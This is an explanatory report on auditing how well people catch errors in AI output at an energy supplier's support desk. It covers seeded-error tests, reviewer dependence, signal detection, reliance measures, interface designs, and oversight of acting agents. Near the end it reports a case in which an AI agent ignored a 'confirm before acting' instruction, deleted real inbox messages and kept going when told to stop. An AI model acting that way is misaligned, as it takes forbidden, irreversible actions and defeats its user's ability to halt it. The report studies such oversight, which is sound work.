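Seeding errors is a more efficient way to measure the catch rate than rechecking drafts. A recheck would have to cover about 1,500 drafts to find 60 errors, but a team can plant 60 in a morning. However, seeded errors don't measure how often the model makes mistakes, and they are useful only if they resemble real errors. A team that has the resources for both methods should use both.

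### How to run a seeded test

No standard procedure exists for AI support tools. The steps below are a synthesis:

1. **Take the errors from real failures.** Complaints, earlier rechecks and failed model evaluations all supply examples. Mistakes that someone makes up at a desk tend to be too obvious or too obscure.
2. **Include omissions.** The team can take a draft that correctly mentions the exit-fee waiver and delete that sentence.
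3. **Hide the seeds.** They belong in the ordinary queue, in the model's usual style, spread over several weeks. Agents should know that the team runs such tests, but not which drafts are part of one.
4. **Remove the seeds before they reach customers.** The system holds a seeded email when the agent presses "send", and the customer gets a correct reply instead. The team also has to delete the seed from the case record, or a billing clerk may find it weeks later.
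5. **Define a catch in advance.** An agent catches a wrong fee by correcting it or by holding the email back, not by editing the greeting.
6. **Record false alarms.** These are correct drafts that an agent wrongly changes or holds back. Without them, an agent who rejected every draft would get a perfect score.

### From caught seeds to escaped errors

Suppose the supplier plants 60 errors of three kinds over a month:

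| Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or date | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong fee | 20 | 13 |
| Omission, such as a missing waiver | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 36 |

The agents caught 36 of the 60 seeds, or 60%. The number of real errors that escape each month is therefore:

10,000 drafts × 0.04 × (1 − 0.60) = 160

With only 60 seeds, the true catch rate could be well above or below 60%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% range of about 47% to 71%. With 400 wrong drafts a month, that means between about 115 and 210 escapes. Halving the width of the range would take four times as many seeds. If agents caught 144 of 240, the range would be 54% to 66%, or about 136 to 185 escapes.

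The total also depends on the mix of errors. The figure of 160 holds only if real errors divide evenly among the three kinds, as the seeds do. If half were omissions and the other two kinds made up a quarter each, 195 would escape, with the same agents and test results. The team can take the real mix from its recheck.

The results measure the team's performance, not that of individual agents. If 12 agents each saw five seeded errors, an agent who catches 60% of errors on average would catch two or fewer of the five about a third of the time. A manager who disciplined agents based on these scores would often discipline the wrong ones.

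Small tests are also poor at showing improvement. If agents caught 36 of 60 seeds before the team changed the screen and 45 of 60 afterward, the difference could still be chance. Langer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, or whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. Both can alter the result, so repeating the test after either one is a sensible minimum.

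### Adding a second reviewer

To catch some of the 160 errors that escape, the supplier might have a second agent read every email before it goes out. If this agent also misses 40% of errors, 64 errors (160 × 0.4) would remain only if the agent is as likely to catch an error that a colleague missed as any other error.

That is unlikely even if the two agents never influence each other, because some errors are harder to catch than others. In the seeded test, agents missed 10% of wrong names and dates, 35% of wrong fees and 75% of omissions. Most of the errors that get past the first agent are therefore omissions, which the second agent is also likely to miss. If both agents miss each kind of error at these rates, and the real errors are split evenly among the three kinds, 93 get past both agents instead of 64.

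The agents probably do influence each other, and engineers in the nuclear industry have a method for estimating how much this matters. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's handbook for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). It sorts pairs of human actions into five levels of dependence, according to how far a failure in one makes a failure in the next more likely. Under "high dependence", the second person's miss rate lies halfway between its normal value and 100%:

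(1 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.7

The second agent would then miss 70% of the 160 errors, and 112 would escape. The THERP equations give these results for the supplier:

| Level of dependence | Share of the first agent's missed errors that the second agent also misses | Errors that escape each month |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 40% | 64 |
| Low | 43% | 69 |
| Moderate | 49% | 78 |
| High | 70% | 112 |
| Complete | 100% | 160 |

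If the second agent spent 90 seconds on each email, the extra reviews would take 250 hours a month. Under high dependence, they would stop 48 errors, which is more than five hours of review for each one. With independent reviewers, the same hours of review would stop 96 errors.

The percentages in THERP are judgements rather than measurements. A 1980 draft of the handbook calls them interim values. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) notes that engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades, although the values had no documented technical basis.

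Yang and Park estimated dependence from mistakes student operators made on a nuclear plant simulator. In the eight pairs of actions they list, it ranged from about 20% to 100%, while the handbook uses 50% for high dependence. Applied to the supplier, that range would give 83 to 160 escapes. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and the pairs are successive actions in one operating procedure, not one person checking another's work.

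Later NRC guidance on SPAR-H, a method that adapts THERP, also warns against applying THERP's approach uncritically to larger tasks. So 112 is reasonable as a warning but not as a forecast.

### Why the second reviewer trusts the first

The second agent sees the email after a colleague has tidied the greeting and approved it. The approval is a trust cue, and it would look the same if the exit fee were wrong. The SPAR-H guidance lists dependence as likely when the checker and the operator know each other well, trust each other and don't use a form for the check. The THERP handbook also describes dependence as increasing when two people have similar training, status and responsibilities. Two agents from the same support team fit both descriptions.

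Swain and Guttmann explain the levels of dependence with a tax return. If someone checks a column of figures by adding it again from top to bottom, they will probably repeat any mistake, so dependence is high. If they add it from bottom to top, dependence is low, but they may again misread a 3 that looks like an 8. If they wait 24 hours and redo the sums without looking at the old ones, the two attempts are practically independent. Waiting helps much less with an ambiguous instruction, which they are likely to misread the same way the next day.

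A tax adviser who works only from a client's figures can't detect a believable but false record of expenses. Similarly, two support agents couldn't detect the mistake about the exit fee if they checked the email only against the chatbot transcript, where the mistake began.

The supplier can reduce dependence by having the second agent read the customer's question and the tariff terms, and decide on the answer, before she opens the approved email. She then has evidence her colleague may not have used. This is closer to the tax example's second day than a quick reread is. It also takes longer, so the supplier may want to use it only for emails about fees and refunds.

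The team can measure dependence by letting the seeds that the first agent misses go on to the second. In the earlier test, 24 seeds would reach the second agent. If she missed 17 of them, her miss rate would be 71%, with a 95% interval from 51% to 85%. The interval is wide, but it excludes the 40% miss rate that independence would imply.

### Telling suspicion from skill

An agent can catch more errors by recognising them better or by doubting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI. Sensitivity is how well someone can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one given the evidence they perceive.

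Suppose that every draft gives an agent some sense that something is off. Wrong drafts tend to cause a stronger sense than correct ones, but the two overlap, so the agent has to set a threshold for raising the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more errors and also flags more correct drafts. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two kinds of draft are in the agent's mind, wherever the threshold lies:

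d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong drafts that the agent flags. It equals the catch rate if every flag leads to a correction. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the agent flags. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. An agent with a 60% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53.

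The table compares two invented agents, Asha and Ben, as if each had reviewed all 10,000 drafts.

| | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.53 | 1.52 |
| Wrong drafts flagged, out of 400 | 240 | 320 |
| Correct drafts flagged, out of 9,600 | 960 | 2,400 |

Ben is more suspicious than Asha but no better at telling correct drafts from wrong ones. A manager who looked only at catch rates would miss this and ask him to train the others. Ben flags 80 more errors than Asha but also 1,440 more correct drafts, or 18 extra false alarms for each extra error. If each false alarm takes three minutes to check, he spends 54 more minutes on false alarms for each extra error he catches. That could be worthwhile if the error is a missing medical need, but wasteful if it is a misspelt street name.

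Being more suspicious of AI output doesn't always help. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take advice from AI and shows that the best bias depends on who is more accurate. In the model, a person about as accurate as the AI does best by leaning towards neither acceptance nor rejection, while a less accurate person does better by leaning towards acceptance. A new agent who distrusted every draft might therefore make the emails worse.

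A single performance score can hide such differences. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation affects how much evidence a person thinks is enough, and therefore which errors they make. A team can see this happen if it records hits and false alarms. If both rise after a training session, the agents have probably become more cautious. If hits rise while false alarms stay level, the agents have become better at recognising errors.

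The calculation still needs an agreed definition of an error. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection to unfair outputs, but point out that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. The supplier would need such a standard before testing whether agents notice drafts that unfairly refuse goodwill payments.

### Measuring reliance in both directions

False alarms are one problem with too much doubt. Researchers who study reliance also want to know whether people accept the AI's help when they need it. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this in 2023, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the cases they are based on. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer.

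**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, counting only cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Suppose agents answer 200 customer questions in a training session before they see any drafts. In 40 cases the agent is wrong and the draft is right, and the agent switches to the draft in 30, so RAIR is 75%. In 20 cases the agent is right and the draft is wrong, and the agent keeps their own answer in 12, so RSR is 60%.

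Averaging RAIR and RSR would hide useful information, because a change to the product can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples accepted more good advice (higher RAIR) than those who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they also gave up more of their own right answers (lower RSR) than people who saw no explanation.

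Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. A company that reported only the overall gain might conclude that its users had become better at catching errors.

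Unlike the catch rate, RSR covers only errors where the person already knew the right answer. It leaves out cases where the agent and the draft are both wrong, as when a new agent has never heard of the fee waiver. That agent could still catch the error by looking up the policy, and a trust audit has to record whether they do. The measures need the person's own answer first, so they suit a training session, while seeded errors suit the live queue.

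### What ordinary usage data can show

Most companies already have data that is easier to collect, such as edits, reading times, clicks and survey answers. These data don't measure how many errors get through, but some can show that a check did not happen.

**Edit rate.** Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's drafts with the final texts, both sentence by sentence and over the whole message. This shows how much of the AI's output people adopt, and which parts, but not whether they were right to adopt it, since an agent should leave a correct draft alone.

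**Time per item** can show that an agent skipped a check. If finding the exit-fee clause takes three minutes and an agent sends the email after 20 seconds, the agent didn't look it up. A longer time is weak evidence that the agent checked, because the agent may have been rewording a sentence or answering the phone.

**Source clicks.** Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who rely heavily on an AI and rarely verify its output may be overrelying, even if other measures look good. Source clicks are an imperfect measure of verification, though, because an experienced agent who knows the fee has no reason to click, and a new agent may open the tariff page without finding the clause. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence reported less reliance on the AI, while people who used its explanations reported more. A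 count that combined the two kinds of click would hide this difference.

**Trust surveys.** In the same study, people who reported relying more on the AI followed its recommendations more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour (a moderate correlation of 0.425). A survey also can't measure whether the advice people followed was right.

A seeded test can show which of these signals deserve attention. If, for example, agents who open the tariff page catch 80% of the wrong fees and those who don't catch 40%, the supplier could watch the share of fee emails in which agents open the page, and investigate if it falls. Without such a test, the company would only be assuming that opening the page helps agents catch errors.

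### When errors are rare

A test that uses planted errors may overstate the catch rate. Planting makes errors more common than they are in ordinary work, and people are better at finding things that turn up often.

The evidence comes mainly from visual search, in which people look for an object in a picture. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The problem matters in breast screening, where *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

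Researchers have proposed several causes of the low-prevalence effect. In one, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so too quickly. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in the threshold for reporting a target, known in signal detection theory as response bias. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people's searches for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

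Reading an email differs from searching an X-ray, and these studies don't show how large the effect would be at a support desk. If agents caught 60% of seeded errors but only 45% of errors in ordinary work, 220 errors would get through each month, rather than the 160 estimated from the seeded errors.

The supplier can limit the problem by spreading the seeds out. Sixty extra errors among 10,000 drafts raise the share of wrong drafts from 4% to about 4.6%, which agents are unlikely to notice. In a training session with 200 drafts, the same 60 errors would affect 30% of the drafts. But a sparse test can still distort the results for a rare kind of error. If drafts leave out a medical need only once a month, ten seeds of that kind make it 11 times as common, and agents may start to look for it.

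The evidence on permanently planting errors to keep people alert is discouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed targets, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. People may have become more willing to report a target without becoming better at recognising one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

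The recheck avoids this problem because the specialist reviews emails that agents handled normally, with errors at their usual frequency. Based on the seeded test, the team expects about eight of the 500 emails in her sample to still contain a mistake. If she finds 15, she can see from the original drafts whether the model made more errors than expected or the agents caught fewer. If the agents caught fewer, the seeds were probably too easy to spot or too frequent, and the team should use the recheck's figure until it has a larger sample.

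## Which interface changes help people notice errors, and which backfire?

Once the energy supplier knows how many errors its agents miss, it can change the screen and run the test again. Designers have tried making answers easier to check, showing how uncertain the system is, making people think before they accept an answer, and warning them that the answer may be wrong, but each approach can backfire. As in the seeded tests, a team has to count false alarms as well as caught errors to see whether a change has worked.

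### Why people skip a check

Someone who accepts a wrong answer may have decided, without much thought, that checking wasn't worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe this as a weighing of costs and benefits. Checking costs time and mental effort, and it pays off only if the answer is wrong and the mistake matters to the person checking. In money terms, a simplified version of their account is:

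gain from checking = perceived chance of an error × loss if the error gets through − cost of checking

Suppose a customer thinks there is a 5% chance that the chatbot is wrong about the £45 exit fee, so a check is worth £2.25 to her. If she needs ten minutes to find her contract and values her time at £15 an hour, the check costs £2.50 and she skips it. If the tariff clause is beside the answer, reading it takes 20 seconds, which costs her about 8p, and she reads it. A support agent who sends the same mistake doesn't lose £45, so even a quick check may not seem worthwhile. (All these figures are invented.)

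Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people had to pick the true exit from a maze out of four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the screen highlighted the AI's route than when it showed no route. Highlighting made no difference in the smallest mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves. When the AI described its route in words ("left, left, up"), people accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no route.

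In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

This account may explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. To check the explanation, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient, which was about as much work as judging the whole meal.

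### Sources beside the answer

Links to sources should make answers easier to check, and they helped in one careful experiment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three working links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's.

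| Shown with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's mistakes sounded plausible. Links alone cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by six, so people became better at telling the two apart. Their d′, the signal-detection measure of that ability, rose from about −0.33 to 0.15. A negative d′ means that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones.

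Even with links, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Since participants chose whether to click, part of the difference in accuracy may come from more careful people clicking more.

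Links can also create unwarranted trust in answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask a chatbot anything they liked and rate their trust in each answer. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had taken them at random from other participants' questions, though less than relevant citations did. One citation raised trust as much as five. People hovered over a citation to see its web address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and they tended to give those answers lower trust ratings.

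*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 4,927 American adults saw AI-written search results on topics such as vaccines and gun control. References made people trust the results more and feel more willing to share them, and broken or invented references had the same effect as valid ones.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the benefit that Kim and colleagues found. Li and Aral, like Ding and colleagues, asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim and colleagues recorded which answer people chose. In that experiment, links led fewer people to accept Theta's wrong answers, but they also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, against 4.92 without links). The quality of the links also matters. Kim and colleagues used real and generally accurate sources, so anyone who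 opened one had a good chance of discovering the mistake.

A link therefore makes checking cheaper for the customer, but it can also make an error seem less likely. If a link to the tariff terms lowers her estimate of the chance of an error from 5% to 1%, a check is worth only 45p to her. If the link opens a 40-page document that takes three minutes to search, the check costs 75p and she won't make it. Quoting the clause beside the answer keeps the cost at 8p. *When Should I Trust This?*, a study of ways to mark chatbot answers as reliable or doubtful, cites research in which people engaged more with evidence they could open within the page, for example from a drop-down menu.

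The best choice also depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would answer correctly in 77% of cases with links and an explanation, and in 71% with links alone. But they would also accept 77% of the AI's wrong answers with links and an explanation, compared with 68% with links alone. Links alone would be better for the supplier's answers about fees if one wrong fee did more harm than several needless calls to the support desk.

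### Explanations and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding an explanation made people accept more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. In Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who read the AI's reasoning also agreed with the AI more often. Explanations had the opposite effect in the maze experiments, probably because they were of a different kind. Every wrong route through a maze crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the error. A language model's explanation for a wrong exit fee, by contrast, can be fluent and have no visible flaw.

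Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted the answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Because the contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, other features of those questions may explain some of the difference.

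Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. The energy supplier has an easier option, because it already holds the correct fees in a database. Its software could compare every fee in a draft with the customer's tariff and mark any difference in red. The agent would then see "no exit fee" beside "£45", which is hard to overlook. This wouldn't help if the database was out of date, or if the draft gave the right fee but left out the waiver.

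### Showing how uncertain the system is

If a system marked the answers it was least sure of, people could spend their limited time checking those. This would work only if the marks matched real errors and people understood them.

The wording of an answer can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Rates also differed between similar phrases, at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", but the smaller gaps could be chance. All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase got only about 25 responses.

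*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarises a related experiment that Kim and other colleagues ran in 2024. The phrase "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. However, a system that also hedges when it is right gives people reason to doubt its correct answers.

*When Should I Trust This?* tested labels, percentages and worded statements of a chatbot's confidence on 5,151 people. Each person saw one answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. The researchers randomly assigned each answer high or low confidence, regardless of whether it was right. On a five-point scale, people rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 when the displayed confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The difference was similar for right and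 wrong answers.

Ratings differed by the same amount between correct and wrong answers (3.77 against 3.62). A high-confidence mark on a wrong answer could therefore cancel out the little that people noticed for themselves. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. Ratings don't measure behaviour, though, and the effects were small. People who saw a confidence or source indicator often gave much the same ratings as people who saw none.

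The researchers also interviewed eight users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the source. One assumed that a high confidence score meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, highlighting lowered trust whether the text was green, where the AI was confident, or orange, where it wasn't. The results may differ because Li and Aral tested green highlighting only in a version that also used orange. The questions also differed. Many of Li and Aral's were about disputed policies, and a colour-coded answer to one of those might look less convincing than one about a houseplant.

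Villavicencio and colleagues measured people's behavior as well as their opinions. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw one of three kinds: a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words. Participants could search the web or open links before answering.

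The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram made them check less outside the tool, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. No version reliably improved accuracy, though the researchers suggest the questions may have been too hard.

The word shading came from the probability that the model gave each word:

uncertainty = 1 − probability of the word

A word to which the model gave a 90% probability therefore scored 10%. But this score measures how likely the model was to choose a different word, which may depend more on phrasing than on fact. A model can give a false fee a high probability, and readers may take unshaded text as safe. The groups also saw different designs (a bar, a diagram and coloured text), so the design may explain some of the effects. In another experiment, cited in *When Should I Trust This?*, highlighting uncertain passages did reduce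 overreliance, but people also rejected more correct answers.

Before showing uncertainty to customers, the energy supplier should compare the marks with known errors. Suppose the chatbot marks 200 of its 2,000 weekly answers as doubtful, and these include 40 of the 100 wrong ones. Customers would get a useful hint about the 40, but the other 60 would carry no mark and might look safer than before. The remaining 160 marked answers would be correct, and some customers would needlessly doubt them. (These figures are invented.)

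### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The system might ask for their own judgement first, delay the AI's answer, or ask them a question about it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists and doctors pause to reconsider a diagnosis.

In an influential 2021 study, Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions, which are interface features designed to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these made people accept fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design from satisfaction surveys would probably reject the versions that worked best.

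More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. An AI produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

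People asked to consider assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people asked to consider changed steps accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no exercise. The experiment therefore shows that the assumptions question works better than the changed-step question, but not that either works better than no question. Participants rated the changed-step question as more helpful, even though people who got it accepted more faulty drafts. The exercises didn't significantly increase reported mental workload.

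A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, seems to show that asking people to consider assumptions made them less accurate than giving them no exercise. It reverses both the raw ranking of the four groups and the pattern across tasks, which may mean that the researchers coded the outcome the wrong way round. If so, the adjusted analysis would favour the question about assumptions. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, that question is promising but unproven. The earlier study of web-browsing agents, in which a list of assumptions helped people judge wrong answers, gives some reason to try it.

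Another approach is to show people the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool for food scientists, which uses facts that software extracted from research papers. Users see a summary of the evidence first, then reveal the AI's answer, and can correct the evidence if the system retrieved the wrong facts. Six people with food-science experience examined the evidence before revealing the answer and traced some discrepancies to their causes. The study was qualitative and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many more errors they caught than they would have with an ordinary chatbot.

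The approach does have a limit. Lee and colleagues conclude that users can't verify information that is missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge. In a simpler version of the tool, for example, the question "why is spinach good for gout?" produced a table of recognised terms that included gout but not spinach, so users had to notice that spinach was missing. Likewise, showing the billing clerk the evidence first wouldn't help if the evidence left out the dialysis machine.

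Some designs prompt people to reflect without forcing them to. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built a writing tool that shows how closely a person's text resembles the AI's suggestion. In a test with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed. But the tool doesn't show whether the text is correct, so someone who copied a wrong fee would get the same signal as someone who copied a correct one.

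A confirmation step such as "I have checked this email" is easy to add, but a customer service agent can click it without checking anything. Permission prompts for AI agents have the same weakness. The supplier would do better to make the customer service agent enter something she has to look up, such as the exit fee on the customer's tariff, before the draft opens. After typing "£45", she would probably notice if the draft said there was no fee. But if she had looked up the wrong tariff, she might introduce an error into a correct draft.

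The step also takes time. At 30 seconds per email, it would cost 83 hours a month across all 10,000 drafts, but less than seven hours if the supplier limited it to 800 emails about fees. (These figures are invented too.)

### Warnings

Most major chatbots display a line such as "AI can make mistakes", which is easy to add and meant to make people check more. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users often accept wrong answers despite this warning. One likely reason is that it doesn't show them what to doubt.

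Li and Aral showed people the same information, labelled as AI-generated for some and as ordinary search results for others. The AI label lowered trust and willingness to share. This suggests that people who discount all AI output equally will be less exposed to its mistakes but will also benefit less from its correct answers.

Warnings worked better in other studies. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by Metzger and others in which disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust. In the classification experiment on biased AI advice, warning people about AI error reduced how far they adopted the AI's bias. That is evidence of a change in behaviour, but a result from a classification task may not apply to a customer reading one chatbot answer.

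*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested risk messages with people who used a simulated health chatbot. It measured their trust in language models, their preference for a chatbot or a traditional search, and their confidence in deciding when to rely on the chatbot. These are reasonable goals for a warning, but they don't measure whether people spot wrong answers. People can become more confident in their judgement without it improving. For example, when Theta was wrong, explanations without links raised participants' confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.47, even though they got fewer right.

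The timing of a warning probably matters too. A customer may dismiss a message on her first visit and ask about exit fees three months later. A more specific message next to the answer, such as "Check the exit fee in section 4 before you switch", would reach her when she needs it. It would help mainly by telling her where to look, which makes the check easier.

### Effects on right and wrong answers

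The table gives acceptance rates where the experiments measured them and indicates where they measured only trust. Many of the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, or a simulated AI that was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases. People may check less when errors are rarer, so a team with a more accurate system should expect smaller benefits and test any change with errors it plants deliberately.

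| Change | Acceptance of wrong outputs | Acceptance of right outputs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working, relevant links | Lower (78% to 68%) | Higher (67% to 73%) | Moderate: one experiment with 308 people |
| Broken or irrelevant links | Unknown, but trust rises | Unknown, but trust rises | Good for trust, none for behaviour |
| Written explanation | Slightly higher (78% to 83%) | Higher (67% to 78%) | Moderate: in line with many earlier studies |
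| Evidence that makes the error visible | Lower on hard tasks | Not clear | Moderate in mazes, untested in customer support |
| Hedged wording ("I'm not sure, but...") | Lower | Probably lower if the system hedges when right | Moderate, but sensitive to wording |
| Confidence labels | Unknown, but ratings follow the label | Unknown, but ratings follow the label | Good for ratings, none for behaviour |
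| Highlighted doubtful words | Mixed: agreement rose in one study, overreliance fell in another | Mixed | Weak, because results conflict |
| Own judgement or a delay first | Lower | Lower | Moderate, mostly from before generative AI |
| Questions about the AI's assumptions | Perhaps lower | No clear change | Weak: no significant difference from having no question |
| General disclaimer | Perhaps lower | Perhaps lower | Weak: more evidence on trust than on behaviour |

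## How does the audit change when the AI acts instead of answering?

The energy supplier's agents can stop a wrong email because the system sends it only after they press "send", but it pays refunds without anyone approving them first. When an AI product sends, books, pays or deletes by itself, an error can take effect before anyone sees it. For each action, the auditor therefore asks whether someone can see it in time to stop it and whether they can undo it afterwards.

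Telling the AI to wait doesn't guarantee that it will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. To make the pause dependable, the software has to block deletions until the user clicks a button.

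### Impact and reversibility

In the article that introduced the Decision Node Audit, Yocco also sorts an agent's actions by their impact and by whether the user can reverse them, and gives each combination its own interface pattern.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact** | Act, then show a brief notice or log entry (renaming a file) | Confirm, with a simple undo option (archiving an email) |
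| **High impact** | Act, notify the user and keep a review trail (sending a draft to a client) | Ask for explicit permission first (deleting a server) |

Permission requests interrupt people, so Yocco reserves the most disruptive kind for important, irreversible actions. This is meant to prevent alert fatigue, in which people stop reading messages that appear too often. The same kind of action can fall into different cells. A trading bot might make a $5 trade immediately but pause and show its reasoning before a $50,000 trade.

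Two of the examples seem to be in the wrong cell. A company can't fully reverse an email that quotes a client a price, because a correction won't make the client forget the price. Archiving an email is easy to reverse, so an undo button for it makes little sense in a column for irreversible actions. A team that copied the matrix would let its agent email clients without asking.

The auditor should check what "undo" restores. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats external impact as a separate problem because it found that restoring a system may not reverse consequences elsewhere. For example, a supplier can correct an exit fee in its own records, but that doesn't reverse a switch the customer has already made.

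The matrix also leaves out whether anyone will notice the error:

wrong actions reversed = wrong actions × share noticed in time × share of those still reversible

An undo button makes an agent's errors easier to repair, but it doesn't make them easier to notice. Suppose an agent misfiles 100 documents and users can undo each move for 30 days. If they notice and undo only 10 of the moves in that time, the other 90 documents stay misfiled.

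A £45 refund would probably count as low impact and reversible, so it would only get a log entry, the least visible treatment. But the AI could repeat a mistaken refund hundreds of times, so the auditor should judge impact by the likely total.

Sometimes a team can change the action itself so that errors are easier to catch or undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, dry runs, recycle bins and staged execution where the task allows them. The supplier could make a refund easier to cancel by holding it as a credit on the customer's account before paying it out.

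### Six patterns for agents

Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, an article from February 2026, describes six interface patterns:

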